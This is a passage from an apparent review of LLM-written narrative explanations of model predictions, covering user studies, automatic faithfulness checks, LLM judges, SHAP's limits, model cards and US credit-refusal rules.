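| 82 lay people | Compared a story about a misclassified image with one they had written | The generated story was at least as convincing 75.4% of the time |
| 66 lay people | Said whether a SHAP-based story was a convincing interpretation of a prediction | 93.2% yes |
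| 36 data scientists | Answered the same question with the SHAP chart in view | 77.8% yes |
| 68 lay people | Answered questions about credit decisions, using stories and charts | More correct answers with stories on two of three questions |

The surveys don't support the comparison Marusich and colleagues report, that 93% of general users found the SHAP narratives more convincing than the explanations alone and 90% did so for counterfactual narratives. The 66 lay people saw a list of features and a story but no SHAP chart, and they answered yes or no. The figure for counterfactual stories is 75.4%, and the alternative was the participant's own story. The misunderstanding is understandable, because Martens and colleagues themselves write "more convincing" when they report the 93.2%.

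Of the data scientists, 38.9% said that the narratives made them more confident in their own understanding, but 91.7% expected this benefit for a general audience. Five objected that the narratives made assumptions that weren't necessarily correct, and one wrote that a narrative was "postulating beyond the facts".

The fourth survey is the best evidence that stories help people understand a model. Asked to choose the best one-sentence summary of a decision, 83.8% of participants were right with a story and 33.8% with a chart. Asked how changes in two features would affect the model's decision, 64.7% were right with a story and 48.5% with a chart. A third question showed no clear difference. The prompt required every story to end with a summary, which may explain part of the large gap on the summary question. Each question also concerned a different applicant, so some of the gap could come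 from easier cases.

Participants then decided whether they would grant the loan themselves. Their decisions matched the model's 44.1% of the time with either format. Better understanding of the model didn't lead to more agreement with it. That isn't necessarily bad, but the survey didn't record whether the decisions were right.

Chao and colleagues collected 379 valid questionnaires from non-experts, who rated both a scripted story and SHAP charts. Participants rated each format separately, although the abstract reports that about three quarters rated the stories as "more comprehensible". For questions about why the model didn't give another result, 76.1% agreed that the story was easy to understand and 66.0% agreed that the charts were. The averages on the five-point scale were 3.86 and 3.71. The stories also included SHAP charts, so the study measured the benefit of adding text to charts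 rather than replacing them.

The privacy measures didn't impress the participants. For the same type of question, 59.0% thought the story protected the model's details, compared with 68.6% for the charts. Participants couldn't know what either format revealed, so these figures reflect only their impressions.

### What language models said about 660 explanations

Lukassen and colleagues tested which parts of the process make a good explanation. They forecast each of three test weeks with three machine-learning models and with SARIMAX, a traditional statistical model whose coefficients experts can read. Three language models then wrote 660 texts explaining the forecasts, using up to eight styles of prompt. For the machine-learning forecasts, the prompts contained SHAP values, LIME attributions or no attributions. LIME fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour around a single case.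 The prompts for the SARIMAX forecasts contained no attributions.

No people rated the results. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 scored each text from 1 to 5 on four criteria, and the researchers averaged the two judges' scores. The table shows the averages for the three machine-learning models:

| Attributions in the prompt | Accuracy | Relevance to lay users | Relevance to experts | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
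| SHAP | 4.53 | 4.32 | 3.97 | 4.30 |
| LIME | 4.57 | 4.31 | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| None | 4.49 | 4.31 | 3.78 | 4.38 |

Attributions made a clear difference only to relevance for experts, and the effect was small. Without attributions, the language model was given the forecast, the feature values and the typical error, but not how any feature had affected the forecast. Any reasons in its text had to be guesses based on general knowledge about electricity or on the feature values. The judges still rated these texts almost as highly as the ones based on SHAP, which is worrying for anyone who uses such scores to judge explanations.

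The scoring instructions help to explain this. "Accuracy" meant that the text correctly represented the information in the prompt, regardless of how accurate the forecast was, and the judges were told not to penalise missing information. The weakest forecaster missed actual use by 26% to 36% in the three test weeks, but texts about it scored 4.50 for accuracy, close to the 4.56 for texts about the best machine-learning forecaster. "Helpfulness" was closer to calibration, since the judges rated whether a lay reader could tell from the text how close the forecast was likely to be. But they judged only whether the text seemed to give good guidance, and nobody compared a reader's expectations with the actual error.

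The choice of language model mattered most. Averaged over the criteria, the texts scored 4.66 for DeepSeek-R1, 4.29 for GPT-4o and 3.90 for Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model. Averages on single criteria ranged from 3.39 to 4.78. DeepSeek-R1 was also one of the judges, and language models tend to rate their own output higher. Averaging its scores with GPT-4's reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. All three models are now old, so the ranking has little practical use.

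Adding four worked examples to the prompt lowered the accuracy score from 4.70 to 4.33 but raised helpfulness from 4.36 to 4.53. This is a reason for caution about samples like Explingo's, although the worked examples here came from other subjects and Explingo's samples come from the user's own. Texts about SARIMAX scored lowest among the forecasts without attributions, even though the prompt included its coefficients, so a model that experts can read directly isn't necessarily easier to describe to a householder.

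### What makes a text a narrative

Cedro and Martens define a narrative by four properties, drawn from linguistics and the social sciences. It has a continuous structure, gives causes and effects, reads fluently and uses varied vocabulary. They measure these properties mainly with perplexity, which is how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Low perplexity can be a sign of fluency but also of repetition.

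One of their seven measures tests whether the order of the sentences matters. It compares the perplexity of the original text with that of a shuffled version:

continuous structure = (shuffled perplexity − original perplexity) / original perplexity

Shuffling the narrative about a loan applicant raised its perplexity from 15.10 to 22.89, a relative increase of 0.52. Shuffling the plain description raised its perplexity from 4.65 to 6.49, a relative increase of 0.40. The narrative depended somewhat more on its order.

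Five other measures use the speed at which a text becomes predictable. The researchers calculate perplexity for the first sentence, then for the first two, and so on, and fit a curve to the results:

y(x) = A · rˣ + C

Here x is the number of sentences, C is the level at which perplexity settles, and A is how far above that level the curve starts. A smaller r means a faster fall. Since repetition also makes a text predictable, each measure divides r by the square of a proportion that should be high in a narrative, such as the share of verbs. The seventh measure combines variety with overall perplexity. The results for the two texts were:

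| Property | What the measure uses | Better score | Narrative | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous structure | Effect of shuffling | Higher | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Continuous structure | r and distinct word pairs | Lower | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Continuous structure | r and connecting words | Lower | 16.55 | 25.10 |
| Causes and effects | r and causal phrases | Lower | 222.57 | Undefined |
| Fluency | Distinct word pairs and perplexity | Higher | 0.31 | 0.25 |
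| Varied vocabulary | r and distinct words | Lower | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| Varied vocabulary | r and verbs | Lower | 13.87 | 17.58 |

The causal measure counts 19 words and phrases such as "because" and "therefore". The description contains none, so its score would require division by zero. The narrative contains three: "in turn", "as a result" and "therefore". Since the measure only counts words, it can't distinguish a real cause from an invented one.

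Cedro and Martens show that simpler measures are easy to fool. They wrote a short text that says only that the model made a prediction because it made a prediction, and it scored about as well as the real narrative on vocabulary, verbs and connecting words. Their own measures may share the weakness. Calculated from the figures they give, the nonsense text's fluency score is 0.31, the same as the narrative's. The nonsense text also contains seven causal phrases in six sentences.

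They then compared seven ways of writing explanations on six datasets. Language models generally scored higher than templates, and XAIstories and a variant of it ranked highest. But two of the methods produced only single sentences, and they automatically came last because most of the measures can't be calculated for a single sentence. A template that wrote several sentences did better, and had the best score for connecting words on four of the six datasets. No readers took part, so the study doesn't establish that explanations with higher scores are easier to understand.

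Nor does a high score guarantee that the story is right. Cedro and Martens print several texts about one applicant whom the model rated a good credit risk. The amount of credit had pushed the prediction towards bad risk and the applicant's age, 22, had pushed it towards good risk:

| Text | Credit amount | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | "Positive influence" | "Negative influence" |
| Explingo without samples | Raised the risk | Raised the risk (wrong) |
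| Explingo with rules for writing narratives | Raised the risk | Lowered the risk |
| XAIstories | May signal an ability to repay (wrong) | A possible concern that didn't prevail (wrong) |

The template gives the signs correctly, but a reader who has just learned that the applicant is a good risk will probably take "positive influence" to mean in the applicant's favour. XAIstories gives an account that fits common ideas about young borrowers but gets both directions wrong. We can't tell from one applicant how often this happens, but the example shows why a prompt should state which outcome a positive number favours.

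### Attributions are not causes

The main objection to narrative explanations is that they need causes, while attributions don't supply them. How serious this is depends on the claim. The electricity example allows several:

| Claim | Support from the SHAP values |
|---|---|
| Heavy use last week raised the forecast above the base value | Yes, as an average over the orders in which SHAP reveals the features |
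| Without last week's figure, the forecast would have been 173 kWh | No |
| Using less last week would have reduced use this week | No |
| The family used more because it was cold | No |

The 173 kWh is 195 minus the contribution of 22. But 22 is an average, and last week's figure adds only 20 once the model has the other features, so the expected forecast without it is 175 kWh. To find out what the model would forecast after an ordinary week, someone has to enter an ordinary week's use and run the model again. Chao and colleagues do this for their what-if stories, so they have a firmer basis for saying that a change in the input changed the prediction.

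Rerunning the model still doesn't show what causes the household's energy use. If the family had been away last week and used only 90 kWh, the model might lower its forecast, because a light week usually precedes another. But having been away doesn't make the family use less heating once they are home. The model has learned a pattern that helps with prediction, but it fails when the low figure has an unusual cause.

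Cedro and Martens defend causal narratives by quoting the philosopher Wesley Salmon, who wrote that a narrative explanation "must involve events that are causally relevant" to what it explains. Salmon's condition supports their view that a list of features is a poor explanation. It also rules out much of what language models add, such as an invented cold spell, because these events only sound relevant. A story with such an event is no better an explanation than the list, and it is more likely to mislead.

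Martens and colleagues reply that people also make assumptions when they turn an explanation into a story. That is true, and readers of a bare table may well supply their own causes. One of the data scientists added that checking a story against the numbers is easier than writing one. But readers can only check statements that the numbers cover, and only if they have the numbers.

Writers can do better by keeping two kinds of account separate. Chao and colleagues cite the XAINES project, which distinguishes "ML narratives" about how a model reached its output from "domain narratives" about events in the world. For the household, the ML narrative would be that the date raised the forecast by 9 kWh. A writer could add, as a possible reason, that January weeks in the training data had above-average use, which anyone with the data could check. An explanation based on cold weather would belong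 in the domain narrative, marked as a guess until someone compares it with temperature records.

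## Checking a written account against the explanation and the model

A report on the invented household forecast of 195 kWh can go wrong at three links between the text and the household's meter:

| Link | Example of an error | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Text to attribution table | In the text the public holiday raises the forecast, but the table gives it −6 | The text and the table |
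| Attribution table to model | A feature has a contribution of zero, but changing it changes the forecast | The model, to run it again |
| Model to world | The forecast is 195 kWh, but the household uses 240 | The household's later use |

Most automatic checks cover only the link from text to table, so even a perfect result doesn't show whether the other two links hold. *How good is my story?*, which introduced the checking method that later studies reuse, explicitly assumes that the SHAP table is faithful to the model.

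### Extracting claims and comparing them with the table

The method has two steps. A language model, the extractor, receives the text and a list of features without their SHAP values. For each feature in the text, it returns the rank, sign and value that the text gives, plus any reason offered for the effect. Ordinary code then compares the ranks, signs and values with the table. Three scores come out of this comparison:

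- Rank agreement is the share of features in the right place when ordered by the absolute size of their contributions.
- Sign agreement is the share of features with the right direction, up or down.
- Value agreement is the share of feature values, such as last week's 210 kWh, that match the model's input.

Each score is the number of correct items divided by the number of items that the extractor found in the text. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* also measures completeness, or whether the text mentions each of the most important features.

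Here is a faulty text about the household forecast:

> The time of year (week 3) had the greatest influence and raised the forecast. Last week's use of 120 kWh came second and also raised it. The one public holiday had the smallest influence and raised the forecast slightly.

| Feature | Rank: table / text | Sign: table / text | Value: table / text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last week's use | 1 / 2 | + / + | 210 / 120 |
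| Week of the year | 2 / 1 | + / + | 3 / 3 |
| Public holidays | 3 / 3 | − / + | 1 / 1 |
| **Agreement** | **1/3** | **2/3** | **2/3** |

Completeness is 3/3 because all three features appear. Swapping two ranks lowers rank agreement by two points because both features are then misplaced, so what is arguably one mistake makes rank agreement look worse than the other scores.

The scores also don't reflect how serious an error is. Writing 209 kWh instead of 210 would lower the score as much as writing 120. Leaving the figure out would raise value agreement to 2/2, so a vague text can score higher than a specific one. A sentence such as "you can rely on this forecast" has no rank, sign or value, so it doesn't affect the scores.

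The researchers tested the extractor, GPT-4o, on 60 texts that a language model had written from tables with shuffled SHAP values, and it found errors in all 60. It also flagged 8 of 60 texts by human writers. Seven of these did contain errors or ambiguous wording, so only the eighth was a false alarm, out of 53 texts that the researchers took to be correct. This is a good result, but a text with a single wrong sign would be a harder test, because shuffling a table tends to produce several errors at once.

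Errors were more common in ranks than in signs. The four language models in the study, all from 2024, gave the right sign for at least 96% of features, about the same as the human writers. The humans got 94% to 97% of ranks right, while Llama 3 70B got only 82% to 83%. Shortening the instructions lowered rank agreement by 13 to 19 percentage points for every language model.

No comparable check exists for the reasons that a writer adds. The researchers tried using perplexity as one, because they expected unreasonable claims to be harder for a language model to predict. When they rewrote 47 reasons by hand to make them less sensible, perplexity rose for 42. But it didn't rise consistently for texts based on falsified tables, probably because the language models had generated plausible-sounding reasons for the false attributions.

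The researchers made those falsified tables by reversing the order of the features and flipping every sign. If the language models had described them as faithfully as they described real tables, about 4% of the signs in their texts would have matched the original table, but 15% to 31% did. The texts tended to depart from the falsified table where it contradicted common sense, for example where past failures improved a student's chance of passing. In this experiment those changes happened to restore the correct signs, but with a genuine table they would hide a strange attribution, which may be the reader's best clue that the model being explained has learned something wrong.

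### Revising a text until it passes

He and Martens built extraction into a loop that corrects the text. Each draft covers the four most important features of one prediction and goes through these steps:

1. An agent called the Faithful Evaluator extracts the ranks, signs and values. Code compares them with the SHAP table and returns the name of each faulty feature and the type of error, but not the correct answer.
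2. In some versions, a Faithful Critic looks up the correct answer and turns it into an instruction, such as moving a sentence or reversing a direction. It can do this by fixed rules or have a language model summarise the instructions.
3. In some versions, a Coherence Agent suggests changes that would make the text flow better.
4. The Narrator receives the feedback, the old text and the original prompt, and writes a new version.

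The loop stops when the Evaluator finds no errors, or after two revisions. Versions with a Coherence Agent always run to the end. He and Martens started every version from the same 100 drafts about students, football matches, credit, diabetes and strokes. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in all the roles, the number of texts with reported errors changed as follows:

| Agents giving feedback | Drafts | After one revision | After two |
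|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | 30 | 6 | 3 |
| Evaluator and Critic | 30 | 13 | 9 |
| Evaluator and rule-based Critic | 30 | 10 | 8 |
| Evaluator, Critic and Coherence Agent | 30 | 20 | 28 |
| Evaluator, rule-based Critic and Coherence Agent | 30 | 22 | 25 |

The drop from 30 to 3 is impressive, but He and Martens had chosen the worst of four batches of drafts to leave room for improvement.

The version with the least feedback did best. Even so, Claude could find the correct answers in the SHAP table, which was still in its prompt. It also used its freedom to state the order of importance explicitly, with phrases such as "the second most impactful", and the Evaluator then misread fewer texts. Other language models needed more direction. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, for example, left 14 faulty texts without the Critic and 5 with it.

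The Coherence Agent lowered rank agreement across the 100 texts from 0.905 to 0.860 in the version with the ordinary Critic. In a text about a credit applicant, for example, it advised moving a negative factor so that all the positive ones came together. This reads more smoothly but puts the features in the wrong order of importance. Improving a text's narrative structure can evidently make it less faithful to the table.

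Some errors survived because the feedback was unhelpful. One draft introduced its least important feature with the words "most critically". The Critic asked for the sentences to be reordered, although they were already in the right order, and the Narrator changed nothing. In another case, a lack of family support improved a student's predicted result according to the SHAP table, but the text presented it as a disadvantage.

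The most persistent problem was extraction. If a text describes one influence as "slight" and another as "minor", even a careful reader can't tell which ranks higher. He and Martens tried replacing the single Evaluator with a majority vote among five language models, which cut Claude's best result from three faulty texts to one. In 18 other cases the vote still gave a wrong reading, although DeepSeek had read 13 of those texts correctly. Most models improved little after the first two revisions, even when allowed ten rounds. Longer explanations were also harder, and GPT-5's final rank agreement fell from 0.968 with four features to 0.829 with eight.

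The study's measure of success has a weakness, because the same Evaluator guides the revisions and produces the final error count. Any error it can't detect stays in the text and isn't counted. He and Martens did not look for such errors, partly because the earlier test had found none in 60 faulty texts. But those texts hadn't been rewritten several times to pass an extractor's check. Having people read a sample of the passing texts would provide better evidence.

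### Errors that affect some groups more than others

A high average score can also hide errors that fall mainly on one group. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* covered 400 people with unfavourable predictions, 100 from each of four datasets: German credit applicants, Saudi employees, Portuguese school students and law school applicants. Five language models explained each prediction from the three largest SHAP contributions.

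The predictive models hadn't used protected attributes such as sex, race, age or health. The language models saw them in some prompts but not in others, and in a third version the researchers swapped one attribute, for example relabelling a woman as a man. This allowed them to separate the effect of the label from the effect of everything else in a person's record. After correcting for the large number of tests, they found these significant differences, some between groups and some between versions of the prompt:

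| What the study measured | Significant differences | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to the SHAP table | 19 | GPT-4o mini gave the right direction for the top feature for 37% of female and 70% of male employees |
| Coverage of features | 34 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 added a notice that race and gender played no role for 38% of non-white and 12% of white law applicants |
| Sentiment, from −1 to 1 | 6 | GPT-4.1's texts averaged 0.37 for boys and 0.44 for girls |

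The faithfulness gap among employees came from a mistake about work experience, not from prejudice about women as such. Having one to five years of experience counted in an employee's favour in every case, but GPT-4o mini described it as a drawback in 37 of 39, reasoning that longer experience goes with commitment. The mistake affected women more because 53% of them had that much experience, compared with 26% of the men. The pattern was similar for younger employees, and relabelling them as older made almost no difference.

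In a third of the student cases, all three contributions pointed towards passing, so the language model had to explain an unfavourable decision with only favourable reasons. Two Mistral models presented some of these reasons as risks, writing of "challenges in the past" to students who had never failed a class. Students in poor health more often had only favourable contributions, so they received more of these errors.

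Labels mattered more for coverage and sentiment. When the researchers relabelled non-white law applicants as white, the share of texts with the notice about race and gender fell from 38% to 10%. The notice took up part of the texts' 250-word limit. Non-white applicants' texts mentioned 14.7% of the less important features when the prompt included race and 28.0% when it didn't. Relabelling girls as boys lowered the sentiment score of GPT-4.1's texts from 0.44 to 0.36. The score only counts positive and negative words from a fixed list, so it is a rough guide to tone.

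The two stronger language models showed no significant differences in faithfulness between groups. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 98.6% of signs right overall and GPT-4.1 got 94.4%, compared with 71.2% for GPT-4o mini. But Claude accounted for half of the coverage differences. Withholding protected attributes removed most of the differences in coverage and sentiment, yet it made GPT-4o mini misstate more facts about female employees, and value agreement for them fell from 95.6% to 84.2%. Only the two stronger models with the attributes withheld showed no significant differences between groups. With 100 people per dataset, smaller differences could have gone unnoticed.

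### Language models as judges

The fairness study used an extractor from a company whose models had written none of the texts, and a manual check found its output fully correct for 94 of 100 texts. The extractor only reported what each text contained, and code did the comparison. A language-model judge instead reads the text and scores it directly, as Explingo's Grader does for accuracy. This is simpler to set up but has two known weaknesses.

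A judge that responds to general quality can easily miss numerical errors, because writing 120 instead of 210 leaves the tone, grammar and structure of a text intact. When *NumPert* (2025) edited the numbers in claims, leading language models became much worse at checking those claims against evidence. Warning the models about such edits in the prompt recovered part of the lost performance.

Judge models also miss other kinds of damage. In one test in *MAWILE* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna's verdict moved in the expected direction for only 62.9% of deliberately worsened texts. In *BabelJudge*, KC (2026) damaged ten English texts in five ways, including altering numbers, and had a small, older judge model choose between each original and its damaged version. The judge chose the original 81.5% of the time, but it gave the same verdict in both orders for only 63% of the pairs. Neither result isolates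 numerical errors.

Judges are much more accurate when they can see the source document behind a text. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compared judges with and without that document, using balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 0.5. Judges scored at most 0.587 without the document and at least 0.775 with it. A judge of SHAP narratives therefore needs the SHAP table. It also helps to ask the judge a narrow question. In *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026), researchers gave a judge the table and the correct answer and told it to look only for misquoted data. Three annotators checked 100 of its verdicts and found 92.67% of them right on average.

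The other weakness is that language models favour their own text when they act as judges. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every language model ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding which model wrote each answer removed only about 8% of the bias, so recognising a name can't be the main cause. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research linking the preference to perplexity and likelihood. On that account, a judge gives higher marks to text that is more predictable to it, and its own text is more predictable to it than text from other sources.

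The preference can extend to related models, but the evidence for this is mixed:

| Study | What it found about judges and their own families |
|---|---|
| *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) | A preference in 9 of 12 pairings of different Qwen-based models |
| *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) | Win rates 3.80 and 2.63 points higher for Gemma and Llama, but 2.78 points lower for Qwen |
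| *Play Favorites* (2025) | No family preference among Llama and Mistral models |
| *CAREBench* (2026) | No strong pattern |

Family preference seems real in some cases and usually small, but it could still decide a comparison between two narrators with similar scores. Using a judge from another company is an easy precaution, and leaving the comparison to code removes most of the opportunity for bias.

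### When the attribution table misdescribes the model

Every check so far has treated the SHAP table as the standard. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a small example in which the table itself is misleading. A model has two features, here called A and B, each equal to 0 or 1:

| A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
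| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

Take the case where both features are 1. The output is 1, and it would be 1 whatever B was, because A alone settles it. The base value is the average of the four outputs, 0.75. If only B is known to be 1, the expected output is the average of 1 and 1.5, which is 1.25. SHAP then averages over the two orders in which it can reveal the features:

| Order | Step for A | Step for B |
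|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.75 → 1, or +0.25 | 1 → 1, or 0 |
| B, then A | 1.25 → 1, or −0.25 | 0.75 → 1.25, or +0.50 |
| **SHAP value** | **0** | **+0.25** |

In the table, feature A has a contribution of 0 even though it determines the output, while feature B has a contribution of 0.25 even though it makes no difference. The contributions still add up correctly, since 0.75 + 0 + 0.25 = 1. A text that names B as the only reason for the output would agree with the table, but a reader who changed B would see no effect, while changing A would raise the output to 1.5.

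A defender of SHAP can reply that the calculation is correct, since A's contribution is zero because a rise in one order cancels a fall in the other, not because A has no effect. Létoffé and colleagues use a stricter standard, under which a feature should get zero only if it is irrelevant, meaning that it belongs to no minimal set of features that guarantees the output. The disagreement is about what "contribution" should mean. The stricter standard is more natural for narratives, because readers will take "the main reason for the forecast" to mean something that mattered in this case. Létoffé and colleagues also construct a smooth function with the same problem, so the problem doesn't depend on the sudden jumps of a decision tree.

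It is less clear how often this happens in practice. They propose corrected scores that meet their standard and compare the resulting rankings with SHAP's on 11 datasets, measuring overlap from 0 to 1. They conclude that there is "essentially no correlation", which is too strong for some of the data, since the average overlap ranged from 0 for handwritten digits to 0.84 for a simple iris dataset. A low overlap also shows only that the two methods disagree, so it supports their case against SHAP only for readers who accept their stricter standard.

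A more direct test is to change something inside a model and see whether the effect matches the attribution. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) did this for 116 internal features of a language model. SHAP values had a modest correlation with the size of the effects (0.26 or 0.28, depending on the set-up) but no significant correlation with their direction. Internal features of a language model are very different from the inputs of an electricity forecaster, so these figures don't apply to household forecasts. But they are a reason to test claims about direction, which almost every sentence in a SHAP narrative makes.

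No single score can settle whether an attribution is faithful to its model. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that accepted tests can give their best scores to opposite explanations of the same output. A report that gives one faithfulness score should therefore name the test that produced it.

Testing the specific claim a text makes avoids some of this difficulty, because the result applies directly to what the reader has read. The FAX agent does this by rerunning its game-playing model.

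## Using reports to justify a decision or a choice of model

A text can agree with both the attribution table and the model and still be the wrong document for its purpose. A company may need to show that a model is good enough to deploy, or it may need to tell one applicant why the model's output led to a refusal. These two uses require different reports:

| | Report on a model | Report on a decision |
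|---|---|---|
| Writer | The developer, or the team that chose the model | The organisation that made the decision |
| Readers | Managers, buyers and auditors | The person affected, or someone reviewing the case |
| Necessary content | Intended use, test data, error rates and known limits | The facts used, the main reasons and the model's part in the decision |
| What readers can contest | Whether the tests were fair and the model suits the task | Wrong facts, improper factors or the outcome itself |

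An explanation of a single decision can't replace a report on the model's overall performance, or vice versa. A lender whose model is right 95% of the time still has to tell a refused applicant what counted against her. A regulator can't learn from a refusal letter, however well written, how often the lender turns away people who would have repaid.

### Model cards

The best-known report on a model is the model card, a structured summary that Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) uses an extended version of their template, which covers the model's details, intended uses and users, training and evaluation data, performance measures, results for different groups, ethical considerations, caveats, and practical matters such as hardware. These headings are the same for every model, unlike the findings users saved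 in explAIner, so a missing item is easy to notice.

A complete card would contain much of the performance information that SHAP values lack, but few cards are complete. Toma and colleagues studied 48 cards from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. They chose only popular models with cards of at least 1,000 words, so the sample should be better than average, but 44 cards had no results for combinations of groups (such as older women), and 19 listed no unsuitable uses. Forty-five gave no decision threshold, the score at which a prediction becomes a yes or a no, though many models don't need one. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of 32,111 cards on the same site, found that most had a section on training but developers were increasingly reluctant to discuss limitations.

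### Generating a card automatically

CardGen, the system in *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards* (2024), retrieves passages from a model's files and associated paper, and a language model uses them to answer a series of questions about the model. GPT-3.5 scored the relevance of the answers at about 90 out of 100, 8 to 10 points above a retrieval-only baseline, though a relevant answer can still be wrong. *MetaGAI* (2026) describes a newer process in which several agents retrieve evidence, write drafts, and merge and refine them. Human experts help validate the results.

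Toma and colleagues' system, MCGenie, gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a model's files all at once, without a separate retrieval step. For each of the 48 models, they removed the existing card from the files, added any associated paper, left out uninformative files such as the model's weights, and shortened or removed the longest remaining files. They prompted Gemini to cite a source for every piece of information and to write "Insufficient information" where the files gave no answer.

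Two language models judged each card against the files it cited, and a third settled disagreements. They found no errors in 26 of the 48 cards. Each of the other 22 had errors in one to three of its 34 subsections. About 60% of the errors were mismatches with the cited source, such as a wrong dataset size, and about 23% were claims that no source supported. The rest were citations that the judges couldn't confirm, sometimes because they hadn't received the file. Nobody checked the verdicts by hand, and one of the judges was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had written the cards.

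Some mistakes came from the sources. The card for Whisper large-v3, a speech recogniser, lists 80 input frequency channels and cites the model's paper, but the configuration file specifies 128. A narrative that accurately describes a misleading SHAP table has a similar problem, because its source misrepresents the model.

Omissions are a bigger problem for calibration. The table shows how many of the 48 cards had nothing under a heading:

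| Heading | Human-written cards | Generated cards |
|---|---|---|
| Performance measures | 7 | 15 |
| Results for individual groups or conditions | 14 | 20 |
| Training datasets | 3 | 17 |
| Caveats | 3 | 12 |
| Recommendations | 3 | 11 |
| Decision thresholds | 45 | 33 |
| Preparation of evaluation data | 36 | 20 |

The generated cards filled some gaps, but they more often lacked performance figures and caveats, which readers need most when deciding how far to trust a model. Leaving a heading empty is still better than inventing something. The associated paper was the most important source for the generated cards, but only 26 of the 48 models had one. MCGenie also runs no tests, so it can't detect weaknesses that the developers didn't write down.

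Language models may also make a card more flattering. Toma and colleagues told one to rearrange the human-written cards under the standard headings without adding anything. It still added or misread information about the intended users in 15 cards, usually by assuming a wider audience. In the card for DeepSeek-V2-Chat, it added general claims about safety practices that weren't in the original. A human reviewer should therefore check the sections on intended users and ethics as well as the numbers.

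### What people want to know before deploying a model

Drozdal, Dass and colleagues (2020), in *Trust in AutoML*, studied what people want to know about models built by AutoML software. They gave 20 students with machine-learning experience two packets of screenshots about the same four loan-approval models. Both packets contained the same performance figures and a chart of the most important features. One also contained either charts of the input data or a diagram of how the software created new features from that data.

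| | Basic packet | Packet with the addition |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Average self-rated understanding, from 1 to 5 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Would deploy at least one model | 3 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

This is a large change in willingness to deploy, given that the performance figures stayed the same. It may have been sensible, since charts of the data can show whether a model has learned from suitable cases. But the researchers set no standard for whether the models should be deployed, so we can't tell whether 3 or 16 was closer to the right answer. Each student also saw both packets and could have guessed the study's purpose, and no real loans depended on the answer.

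The same students then ranked 27 kinds of information by their importance for trust:

| Rank | Information |
|---|---|
| 1 | Performance figures |
| 2 | Charts of performance |
| 3 | How the software prepared the raw data |
| 4 | What each column of data means |
| 20 | Which types of model the software considered |
| 24 | How the software divided the data for training and testing |
| 25 | How it created new features |
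| 27 | How it tuned the models' settings |

The low rank for dividing the data is worrying, because good performance figures mean little if the test cases were also in the training data. The students also ranked the creation of new features near the bottom, yet 9 of the 10 who saw the diagram about it would deploy a model. Asking people what they need is evidently a poor way to predict what will persuade them. None of the 27 items covered unsuitable uses or error rates for different groups of people, so the ranking can't show how much these matter to readers.

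No published experiment appears to have tested whether model documentation improves appropriate reliance. *What's documented in AI?* includes an experiment on detailed model cards, but it measured how much people used the models, and more use is an improvement only if the models are good. A better experiment would give people cards for models of known quality, some of them poor, and record which models they chose to deploy.

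### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Credit is a useful test case for reports on decisions because US law has detailed rules about the reasons a lender must give. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses credit, it must give the specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. Saying that the applicant didn't reach the required score isn't enough.

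The official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds several details:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- The lender can't leave out a principal reason, even if its connection with repayment is unclear. The commentary's example is "age of automobile".
- Giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.
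- The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short.
- If an applicant passes the scoring stage and an employee then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from the employee's review.

In effect, the first two rules legally require a notice to be faithful to the lender's system. A language model would break them if it added "unstable employment" because it sounded plausible when the system never scored employment. The rule on wording is much weaker, since it allows a notice to list only the names of factors. Such a notice contains less information than a SHAP table, which also gives a sign and a size for each factor.

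### One refusal with two sets of reasons

Suppose a lender gives points for five factors and approves applicants with at least 200 points. One applicant gets 160. The commentary describes two acceptable ways of selecting the reasons. The lender can find the factors on which she falls furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. These invented figures show both:

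| Factor | Her points | Average, all applicants | Difference | Average, applicants who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 50 | 80 | −30 | 58 | −8 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 40 | −20 | 24 | −4 |
| Debt compared with income | 35 | 50 | −15 | 60 | −25 |
| Savings | 25 | 28 | −3 | 40 | −15 |
| Time in current job | 30 | 27 | +3 | 23 | +7 |
| **Total** | **160** | **225** | **−65** | **205** | **−45** |

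Because the score is a simple sum, the differences are also SHAP values, in the common version of SHAP that treats features as independent. The base value is 225 in one case and 205 in the other, and in both cases the base value and the contributions add up to her score of 160.

If the lender gives two reasons, the first method produces "payment history" and "length of credit history", while the second produces "debt compared with income" and "savings". The two letters would share no reasons, although they concern the same applicant, model and score. Checking either letter against its own attribution table would reveal no error. The reasons differ because people who just passed also tended to have weak credit records, but made up for them with savings and low debts.

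If each letter gave four reasons, both would name the same factors in a different order, which makes this example look less serious. But a letter explaining a model with dozens of factors would still have to leave most of them out.

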